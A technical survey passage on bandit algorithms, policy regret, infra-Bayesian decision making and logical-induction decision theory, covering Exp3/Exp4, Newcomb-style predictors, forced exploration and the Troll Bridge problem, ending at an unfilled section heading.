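Agents usually see only the reward from the option they chose. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapts exponential weights to this case in an algorithm called Exp3, which makes two changes. First, with a small probability $\gamma$ the agent ignores the weights and picks an option uniformly at random, so that it keeps trying options whose early rewards happened to be low. Second, it divides the reward it receives by the probability with which it chose the option. If it chooses an option with probability 0.1 and gets 0.6, it credits that option with 6 and all others with 0. The option gets no credit the other nine times in ten, so its average credit is 0.6, the same as its reward.

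With a suitable $\gamma$, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. For 10 options and a million rounds, this is about 12,600, or 0.013 per round. Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm and any $T$, they construct reward distributions that force regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

Fixed options are a weak standard of comparison if the situation changes from round to round. For Exp4, from the same paper, the standard is any finite set of procedures that each recommend an option, or a probability for each option, in every round. Exp4 weights the procedures instead of the options.

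1. Average the procedures' recommendations according to their weights, and mix in a little uniform randomness.
2. Draw an option from the resulting probabilities, and see what it pays.
3. Credit the option with its reward divided by its probability, and all others with 0.
4. Credit each procedure with the average credit of the options it recommended, and raise its weight exponentially in that credit.

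For example, suppose the agent took an option with probability 0.4 and received a reward of 0.6. The option's credit is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A procedure that recommended it outright also gets 1.5, a procedure that gave it a probability of 0.2 gets 0.3, and a procedure that recommended something else gets nothing.

With $N$ procedures, the expected regret against the best of them is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. This bound depends on the number of procedures only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand procedures to a million raises it by 41%. The bound is on regret averaged over the agent's own random choices. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, note that Exp4's regret can be far from its average, and give a modified version, Exp4.P, whose regret meets a bound of the same order with high probability.

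### A guarantee without beliefs

These results give the regret view a good answer to the bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose the agent faces a million such bets, each on a different digit, with 0.6 as the sure alternative. Let the procedures be "always take the 0.6", "always bet", and a thousand programs that each get one second to guess the digit and bet if they guess 1. Exp4's regret against the best of these is at most about 0.01 per round. The agent will therefore earn close to 0.6 per round if none of the programs can guess the digits, and more if one of them can. It never assigns a probability to a digit, and it needs neither logical omniscience nor a proof that the digits are unpredictable.

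The guarantee holds for every finite number of rounds and every table of rewards, including one that an enemy filled in. A Bayesian guarantee, by contrast, usually requires the agent's prior to have given the truth some probability. The alternatives can be any finite set of procedures that the agent has the resources to run, such as every program up to 100 bits long. There are about $2^{101}$ of these, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 70, so the regret bound is about three times what it is for a thousand programs.

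Exp4 has to run every procedure in every round, and nobody can run $2^{101}$ programs. In practice, the agent competes only with the procedures it has enough computing power to run side by side.

### When the environment reacts

All of this compares the agent with alternatives on the same rewards, which makes sense if the agent's choices don't affect the rewards in later rounds. Pucci de Farias and Megiddo's example of what goes wrong otherwise, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Let both get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and if only one defects, let the defector get 1 and the cooperator 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. After the first round, the two constant policies compare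 as follows:

| Agent's policy | Earns per round | Defecting would have earned on the same opponent's moves | Ordinary regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The policy that gets three times as much reward has the higher regret. Whatever the opponent does, defecting yields at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the regret against always defecting. The share of rounds in which a Hannan-consistent agent cooperates must therefore tend to zero.

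An agent that cares only about the current round, like those in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, should defect against tit-for-tat anyway. But the comparison with a fixed alternative can mislead even that agent if a predictor reacts within the round, as in Newcomb's problem.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain that when the opponent adapts, ordinary regret compares the agent with somebody who makes different choices while the opponent still reacts to the agent's original ones, which is a position nobody could be in. An algorithm can even get low regret by finding and repeatedly taking an option that provokes the opponent into making every option give no reward in the next round. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds no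 natural interpretation of ordinary regret when the opponent adapts.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose to compare the agent with what a fixed option would have earned if the agent had really taken it all along. Write $r_t(c_1,\dots,c_t)$ for the reward in round $t$ as a function of all the choices so far. Policy regret is then

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(c_1,\dots,c_t)\right].$$

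Against tit-for-tat this reverses the verdict. Always cooperating has almost no policy regret, and always defecting has about 0.4 per round.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The opponent can pick an option $y$ that the agent takes in round 1 with probability $p>0$. If the agent takes $y$, the opponent makes every option pay 0 in all later rounds; otherwise, every option pays 1 in those rounds. An agent that always took some other option would earn 1 in every later round, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$. With $K$ options, some option has a probability of at least $1/K$, so randomising the first choice can reduce the policy regret but can't stop it growing in proportion to $T$. Ordinary regret is zero here, because in every round all options pay the same.

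That opponent is rather artificial, but Arora and colleagues give another that resembles the predictors in decision theory. This opponent runs its own copy of Exp3 on the agent's past choices and sets the loss for each option equal to the probability the copy gives it. If the agent is also running Exp3, the agent's probabilities become equal and it keeps losing a fixed amount per round. If it had stuck to any single option, its average loss would have gone to zero.

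An agent can achieve low policy regret if its opponent has a short memory. Suppose rewards depend only on the current choice and the previous $m$ choices (for tit-for-tat, $m=1$). Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length $\tau$, let an ordinary algorithm choose one option for each block, and give it only the block's average reward. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, rewards no longer depend on choices made in earlier blocks. Apart from those $m$ rounds, the average therefore reflects the reward from sticking to that option.

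With blocks of 100 rounds, the algorithm earns more against tit-for-tat by cooperating. A block of cooperation averages at least 0.594 per round and a block of defection at most 0.208, whatever happened in the previous block.

If the ordinary algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Longer blocks reduce the number of contaminated rounds but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3 the best compromise is a block length of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two options, a million rounds, $m=1$ and $\tau=100$, the bound is about 41,000, or 0.04 per round. The agent doesn't need to know $m$, but the guarantee applies only once the blocks are longer than $m$.

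Recent papers limit the opponent's reactions in different ways. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent responds to the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. With $m=1$, this setting includes a predictor who reads the probabilities in the agent's policy, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The agent is then compared with the best policy, where each policy is judged by the response it would have induced, so always one-boxing counts as better than always two-boxing. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything but limits the total strength of its reactions to order $\sqrt T$. Neither restriction implies the other. For example, an opponent that penalises the agent for every switch remembers only one round, but its reactions may be too strong for the second restriction.

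### Judging procedures while the agent follows them

De Farias and Megiddo had already proposed a different approach. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm judges each procedure by its average reward over the rounds in which the agent followed it, without estimating what it would have earned in other rounds. In phase $i$, the algorithm picks a procedure at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average so far. The first time it picks a procedure, it follows it for one round, the second time for two rounds, and so on.

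Against tit-for-tat, the average for "always defect" tends to 0.2 and the average for "always cooperate" tends to 0.6, because the phases grow long enough for the opponent's reaction to dominate the averages. So the agent ends up cooperating in almost every round.

With probability 1, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the long-run average each procedure earned while the agent followed it. (If a procedure's average keeps fluctuating, the comparison uses the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) This holds against any opponent. But the guarantee is limited, because a procedure's results may be poor due to what the agent did earlier, and a learner that has to find things out by trying them can't reliably avoid mistakes it can't undo. De Farias and Megiddo give an example with matching pennies. The opponent has a secret string of 20 moves. If the agent's first 20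 moves match the string, the opponent plays tails in every later round, and the agent can win every time. Otherwise the opponent tosses a fair coin in every later round. One procedure happens to begin with the secret string, but an agent that chooses its first 20 moves at random has only about one chance in a million of matching it, and it can't try again.

To rule this out, de Farias and Megiddo require the opponent to be "flexible". Whatever has happened so far, following a given procedure from then on must lead to the same long-run average reward, and the expected gap between the actual average and this long-run average must shrink at a certain minimum speed. This holds, for example, if the opponent and the procedure are both finite automata and together they always settle into the same group of states. Against a flexible opponent, the algorithm does as well as if it had followed the best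 procedure from the start.

Learning can still be very slow. An agent that explores in phase $i$ with probability $1/i$ will explore only about 14 times in the first million phases, and those explorations are split among all the procedures. A follow-up paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (de Farias and Megiddo), shows that at this rate the number of phases needed to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially as the accuracy becomes finer. With probability $1/\sqrt i$, the agent would explore about 2,000 times, and the number of phases needed grows only polynomially. Exploring at a constant rate lets the agent notice if the environment changes, but it never quite reaches the best procedure's average.

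### Infinitely many procedures

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the idea to infinitely many procedures. An agent can't treat infinitely many equally, so each procedure gets a positive starting weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Procedures with small weights join later, so the agent considers only finitely many at any time. In each round it either explores, picking a procedure according to the starting weights, or follows a noisy leader, much as Hannan's player does. The leader is the procedure with the lowest score after adding a penalty for a small starting weight and subtracting a random number.

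To cope with opponents that react, the algorithm gives the chosen procedure control for blocks of rounds that grow longer over time. The procedures can be all programs for a universal computer, each with weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, with any program that runs too long cut off. The algorithm can then run on an actual computer and does as well in the long run as any program within the time limits, provided we judge each program on the history that actually occurred. If a good program can always bring the environment back to its best state within a fixed number of steps, as it can against tit-for-tat, the algorithm also does as well as if it had followed that program from the start.

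The guarantee has almost no practical value. Average regret shrinks like $T^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The bound also contains a constant that grows like the 22nd power of one over the starting weight, which is about $10^{66}$ rounds for a 10-bit program. The blocks grow slowly, reaching a length of two only at block 65,536. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* says the bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of procedures. A different choice of settings brings the rate close to $T^{-1/3}$ but makes the constant even larger.

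The paper's simulations suggest that the difficulty isn't only in the bounds. In the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the algorithm learned to stand firm against any opponent that gives way after a fixed number of rounds, however stubborn. It gave way to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that learned faster, but AIXI didn't learn to stand firm against a stubborn opponent of the first kind. Poland and Hutter took this as a reason to doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best everywhere.

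### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, changes the standard of comparison again. A Bayesian model gives each option a single probability distribution over outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian model gives it a set of distributions. The environment may pick any distribution in the set each round, and its choice can depend on what has happened so far. A household robot, for instance, might use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but know only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

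The agent judges an option by its worst case within the set. If $M(a)$ is the set that model $M$ gives to option $a$, the option is worth

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

and the highest of these values, $\max_a f^M(a)$, is the model's maximin value. On the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a model might say only that the risky option pays something between 0 and 1. Its worst case is 0, so the agent takes the sure 1/2 without any need for a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer's coin-free solution for the buyer of boxes works in much the same way.

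Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret against the maximin value $\max_a f^M(a)$ of a true model $M$, meaning one whose sets contain what the environment does. The regret after $T$ rounds is $T\max_a f^M(a)$ minus what the agent earned. Several models can be true at once, and the agent needs low regret against each of them, so matching the value of the most pessimistic one may not be enough. If "this option pays at least 0.3" and "this option pays at least 0.7" both hold, the agent has to earn nearly 0.7 per round.

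In some environments where a choice affects what the agent faces later, regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. This is one reason to measure regret against the maximin value instead, which avoids this growth.

One part of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm predicts what each option will lead to. The other chooses probabilities for the options to keep the agent's shortfall small under every model that its evidence can't yet distinguish from the prediction. How well this works depends on their fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the shortfall the agent must accept when its predictions have a given error. If the coefficient shrinks like some positive power of the error, and good predictions are available, regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient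 shrinks more slowly than every such power.

The predictions come from a simulated betting market, as in logical induction. Each model has a bettor, whose wealth grows if its model is true and the market's odds are wrong. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model can't win without limit, because its wealth can't exceed that total, so the market's total error must stay small. With 1,000 models and 99% confidence, the total squared error is at most about 12, however long the run. Appel and Kosoy credit the idea partly to earlier work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who invented logical induction. The bettors in Appel and Kosoy's market bet on what the agent observes after each choice, whereas those in a logical inductor's market bet on mathematical statements.

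One extra bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market expects. Appel and Kosoy explain its purpose with an example in which an option always gives a reward of 0.8. A true model implies that the reward is at least 0.7, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor cannot profit, but the agent would get less than it expected in every round. The extra bettor profits until the market corrects its prediction.

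For a large class of problems with a linear structure, the resulting regret is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same is true for multi-step episodes in which the environment can choose each step's outcome within limits. The best earlier bound for these episodes was of order $T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy did not address how much computation this takes in general, and their algorithm for episodes isn't efficient.

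*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case where an agent can achieve low regret efficiently. Options are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each model is a set of linear equations for the average outcome of each option. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the agent takes one option for a whole block of rounds to average out the noise. It keeps an ellipsoid of results it considers possible, enlarges the ellipsoid when a block's average falls outside it, and takes the option with the best worst case inside it. This gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The full algorithm reduces regret to order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, with computation that grows only polynomially. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ here. Several small generalisations of the problem are already NP-hard, so nobody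 expects an efficient algorithm for them.

They want to handle environments that contain other agents like the learner. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may lie outside that class, so two such learners can face each other without either having an exact model of the other. A model that only narrows down what the other agent might do can still be true.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

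In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple decisions in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary probability model in four two-option problems, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues then let an unknown mechanism choose each option's chance of paying 1 afresh in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for option 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for option 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes option 2, because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3. It loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the better option, while an agent committed to option 1 can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge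 that a Bayesian who spread the probability evenly would also choose option 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also never switches to option 1, even if option 1 pays more round after round. They defend this because an adversary could be luring the agent into switching.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability $q=(2\alpha-1)p+1-\alpha$. The agent's expected reward is $10q+(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if $\alpha$ is below 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy. With a perfect predictor it earned 10, whereas a two-boxer gets 1.

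This success has little to do with worst cases. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn, so each policy had a single expected reward. Any agent that compares whole policies by expected reward would have done the same.

The most informative experiment has two options that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an order the agent doesn't know. In a "risky" world the better-paying option also carries some chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which option pays more, but plans for the worst case on whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that it is. The table gives the median total regret against the best policy for the true world, and how often a catastrophe occurred:

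| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents here always took the option that looked best. Thompson sampling adds randomness by acting on a model drawn from the agent's current beliefs. It hardly helped the agent with the wrong expectations, which still had a median regret of 595.2.

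Planning for the worst case protected the agent from a bad prior but had no advantage over a good one. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. An agent that takes the worse option 100 times, losing 0.4 each time, has a regret of 40. Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they haven't yet shown in a working agent the $\sqrt T$ behaviour that Appel and Kosoy proved possible.

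## Logical induction: estimate each act's value and explore by force

A regret minimiser can bet well on the digits of π without ever assigning a probability to any digit. An agent could instead work out such probabilities and then choose by expected reward, as usual. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities day by day. The statements include claims about what a given program will output and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

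### A market in mathematical statements

The probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ is the price on day $n$ of a share that pays \$1 if the statement $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow "deductive process" keeps adding proved statements to a list. On day $n$, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof at most $n$ characters long.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. It can use the whole history of prices, but its running time on day $n$ may grow only polynomially in $n$. On any day, many ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements are consistent with those proved so far, and the trader's holdings have a value under each. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such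 trader exploits.

Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $t/2$ dollars by then and gains 50 cents a day forever after, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Statements about the market's own prices require an extra condition on traders. Take the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". At any price under 50 cents it is true and a share is worth \$1, and at any other price it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought in the first case and sold in the second would always profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must then place no order at some price in between, and the market can set that price. The price ends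 up close to 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle had to output "yes" half the time.

The logical induction algorithm simulates a growing number of traders. Each day it searches for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. The gains it allows shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. The algorithm works for any computable deductive process.

If no efficient method can predict the binary digits of π, the price of "the $n$-th digit is 1" must approach 1/2, or some trader would profit. An agent that must repeatedly choose between a bet on a remote digit and a sure 0.6 will therefore come to take the 0.6. Where there is a pattern, prices come to follow it, often long before the proofs arrive. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, prices come to reflect this for each new run, even if no proof covers all runs.

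These results hold only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about any particular day. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes resources and its known rates of convergence are poor.

### From prices to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues did not present their algorithm as a way of making decisions, but its prices provide what a calculation of expected reward needs. The probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ is

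$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\mid\psi)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi\wedge\psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)},$$

and the expected value of an unknown quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{P}_n\!\left(X>\tfrac{i}{n}\right).$$

For example, if on day 4 the statements that $X$ exceeds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 have prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then the expected value of $X$ is $2.4/4=0.6$.

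The natural proposal is for the agent to consult such a market about itself. Let $A_n$ be its act in round $n$ and $U_n$ its reward. Programs produce both, so the market prices statements about them. From these prices, the agent computes $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=a)$, the expected reward given that it takes act $a$, for each available act. It then takes the act with the highest expected reward. This is evidential decision theory for an agent that need not know everything that follows from its own source code.

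### Five or ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that the proposal can fail in a very easy problem. The agent can take \$5, for a reward of 0.5, or \$10, for a reward of 1. It should take the \$10, but with some logical inductors it takes the \$5 forever.

The reason lies in how conditional bets work. Suppose a trader wants a bet on $\varphi$ that counts only if $\psi$ is true. Let $c$ be the current price of $\varphi$ given $\psi$, which is the price of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$. The trader buys one share in "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" and sells $c$ shares in $\psi$, so the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If $\psi$ is true, the trader gains $1-c$ when $\varphi$ is true and loses $c$ when it is false. If $\psi$ is false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void.

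Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional bets to hold the expected reward at 0.5 given the 5 and near 0 given the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A rival that knows the 10 is worth 1 can't profit, because its bets about the 10 are void too. The wrong price therefore survives, even though no trader exploits the market.

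Garrabrant's example depends on a lopsided market, so it doesn't show that every logical inductor fails. This particular problem is also easy to fix by making the prices consistent with whatever the agent has already proved, because the reward for taking the 10 follows from the problem's definition. The fix doesn't help in the usual situation, where the agent can't prove what its acts yield and has to learn it from experience.

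One might also reply that an agent which always takes the 5 simply prefers it. But the problem states what the agent is trying to get, and the agent gets half of what it could. (A boundedly rational inductive agent escapes because it must test a hypothesis that keeps promising more than it expects.)

Estimates for unlikely acts are poor even without a rich trader. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If the agent takes an act with probability 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the price of "it takes the act and gets the reward" becomes an error of 0.5 in the conditional estimate.

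Agents that reason purely by proof can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking the 5 yields $x$, and taking the 10 yields $y$". If it finds a proof with $x>y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let $S$ be the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0". If the agent can prove $S$, it takes the 5. The first half of $S$ is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the 10 and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can prove that a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true, so by Löb's theorem (1955) it can prove $S$ itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

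An agent can still choose for bad reasons even if it is somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and knows that only a cosmic ray hitting its circuits could make it turn right. It expects a right turn to go badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time. If that is its only reason for turning left, its reasoning is flawed.

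### Exploring on purpose

The standard repair is to force the agent to try every act now and then. In Garrabrant's version it follows three rules, with a small number $\varepsilon$ such as 0.01:

1. If the market gives taking the 5 a probability below $\varepsilon$, take the 5.
2. If the market gives taking the 10 a probability below $\varepsilon$, take the 10.
3. Otherwise, take the act with the higher conditional expected reward.

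The agent therefore takes any act whose market price is too close to 0, which doesn't require flipping a coin. This rule keeps the price of the rejected act from settling near 0. The agent ends up taking that act about once in a hundred rounds, and the market can't predict which ones. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the 10, and eventually runs out of money. In the long run the agent takes the 10 about 99% of the time and averages about 0.995.

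Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew in advance that a round was an ordinary one, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about them from exploring.

With this repair, the agent keeps taking acts it believes to be bad, and in some problems a single one could be disastrous. The usual reason to explore is that the information will later bring in more reward than exploring gives up. *Musings on Exploration* observes that this reason doesn't apply here, because each round has a separate reward and the agent maximises only that.

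The other drawback is that an act may have different results when the agent explores it than when the agent chooses it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an explorer who applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants a guard who won't steal. An exploratory theft might turn out well for the applicant, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it as a one-off. But the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing.

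### What exploration teaches in Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own market. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but it also gets 100 times the probability its market gave to its taking the 5:

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, and leaving out the division by 1,000, the rewards are:

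| The agent's habit | Market's probability of the 5 | Taking the 5 pays | Taking the 10 pays | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly always takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| Nearly always takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

An agent with the habit in the top row earns over nine times as much as one with the habit in the bottom row, but it doesn't keep that habit. In the rare rounds when it explores the 10, the market has given this a low probability, so the agent gets 109 instead of 104. It learns that taking the 10 yields 5 more and switches. The market's probability for the 10 then rises, which moves the agent to the bottom row. Exploring the 5 from there yields 6 instead of 11, so the agent doesn't switch back. Its estimates are accurate for a single round with the market's probability held fixed, but following them loses it the large reward.

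If the predictor were strong enough to foresee each exploration, exploring the 5 would pay 105 and exploring the 10 would pay 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5 instead. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its pseudo-random choices.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Even if both start by cooperating, the opponent can't foresee an exploratory defection, so the agent does better by defecting in that round. The agent learns to defect, the opponent gradually learns to expect this and copies it, and both end up defecting. The agent never connects the opponent's change in behaviour with its own.

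Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. Suppose only the agent sees a fair coin flip each round. On tails, the agent gets the amount it takes. On heads, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 on tails. The best policy is to take the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails, which pays 110 and 5, or 57.5 on average. But once the agent has seen the coin, taking the 10 always pays 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 every time and averages about 10. Exploring can't correct this, because taking the 5 never increases the agent's payoff in that round.

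A Bayesian agent could avoid the loss by choosing its whole policy from its prior beliefs, as if it hadn't yet seen the coin. This is called updateless decision theory. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with a logical inductor, which has no such prior to go back to.

### Exploring less and less

The agent could reduce the harm from bad acts by letting its exploration rate fall to zero, but the rate must not fall too fast. If it explores with probability $2^{-n}$ in round $n$, it can expect to explore only once in total, and a rich trader could easily survive the loss. If it explores with probability $1/n$, the rate still goes to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

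This rule can still fail if some rounds matter more than others. Suppose the important rounds are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities $1/n$ for those rounds add up to only 1, so a trader could distort the prices in just those rounds and lose a limited amount. Garrabrant solves this by giving a positive weight $w(S)$ to every set $S$ of rounds that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If round $n$ is the $k$-th member of $S$, then $S$ adds $w(S)/k$ to the probability of exploring in that round. With a weight of 0.1, the powers of two add 0.01 in round 1,024, where the simple rule gives about 0.001. The expected number of explorations in every such infinite set is then unlimited, and the overall rate of exploration still goes to zero.

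The agent's explorations depend on its market's prices, so one has to prove that they go on for ever. The obvious argument is that if they stopped, a trader could make unlimited money by selling shares in "the agent will explore in round $n$", but this can fail because news of whether the agent explored may take a very long time to arrive. A trader that keeps selling while it waits could build up unlimited possible debts, and then its gains don't count as exploitation. If it instead waits for each result before selling again, it may trade so rarely that its total gain stays finite.

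The argument works again if a fast program can pick out an endless series of rounds in which each result arrives before the next round of the series. The agent must then explore infinitely often within that series. This is enough for most practical purposes, since real agents usually find out what they did. But a falling exploration rate doesn't solve Newcomb's problem, because the explorations are still unforeseen and the agent learns the same lesson from them, only more slowly.

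### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem designed to penalise exploration, and Sam Eisenstat obtained most of the results about it. An agent gets 0.5 if it stays where it is and 1 if it crosses a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses because it is exploring or because its logic is inconsistent.

An agent that learns only from experience may do well or badly, depending on its initial estimate of crossing's value. If the estimate is low, the agent crosses only when it explores, the troll blows up the bridge every time, and the agent never learns that it could cross safely on purpose. If the estimate is high, it crosses in the first round and keeps crossing.

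An agent that can reason about its own program does worse, because it can follow this argument:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays 0.
2. Then I value staying more, so I won't cross because it looks best.
3. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring or my logic must be inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does pay 0.

A proof that crossing yields 0 would therefore make that claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the claim. It stays because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion were only a millionth worse than staying.

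A forced explorer with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. A variant of logical induction that limits how many bets each trader can make avoids this. In that variant, a proof doesn't guarantee that the market price will match what was proved, so step 2 fails and the agent crosses. This solution is uncomfortable because making prices match proofs more closely would improve the agent's mathematics but make it worse at crossing the bridge.

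*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because no learner can work out what its acts cause if every experiment is sabotaged. Similar trolls defeat most bandit algorithms. Some algorithms add a bonus to their estimate of an option's value when trying it would bring information, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. Thompson sampling is also vulnerable, though it first looked like an exception. A commenter pointed out that it randomises too, so a troll could target the rounds in which it crosses without ranking crossing first. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought of trying something unusual.

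This defence works well for learners that rely on experience alone, since nobody can expect them to learn from sabotaged trials. It is weaker for the agent that follows the proof. That agent may have crossed safely a thousand times, and then stops because of an argument that depends on its own refusal to cross. The troll sabotaged none of those crossings, so the fault seems to lie in how the agent estimates what would happen if it crossed.

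For this reason, Demski calls the problem "real and concerning" in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He says that agents which rely on conditional expectations do silly things here, but he also defends those expectations. If an agent's estimate of what an act would yield differs from its expected reward given that it takes the act, he can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He suggests, as one way out, requiring the two numbers to be equal while still treating them as different things.

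### Work from 2025 and 2026

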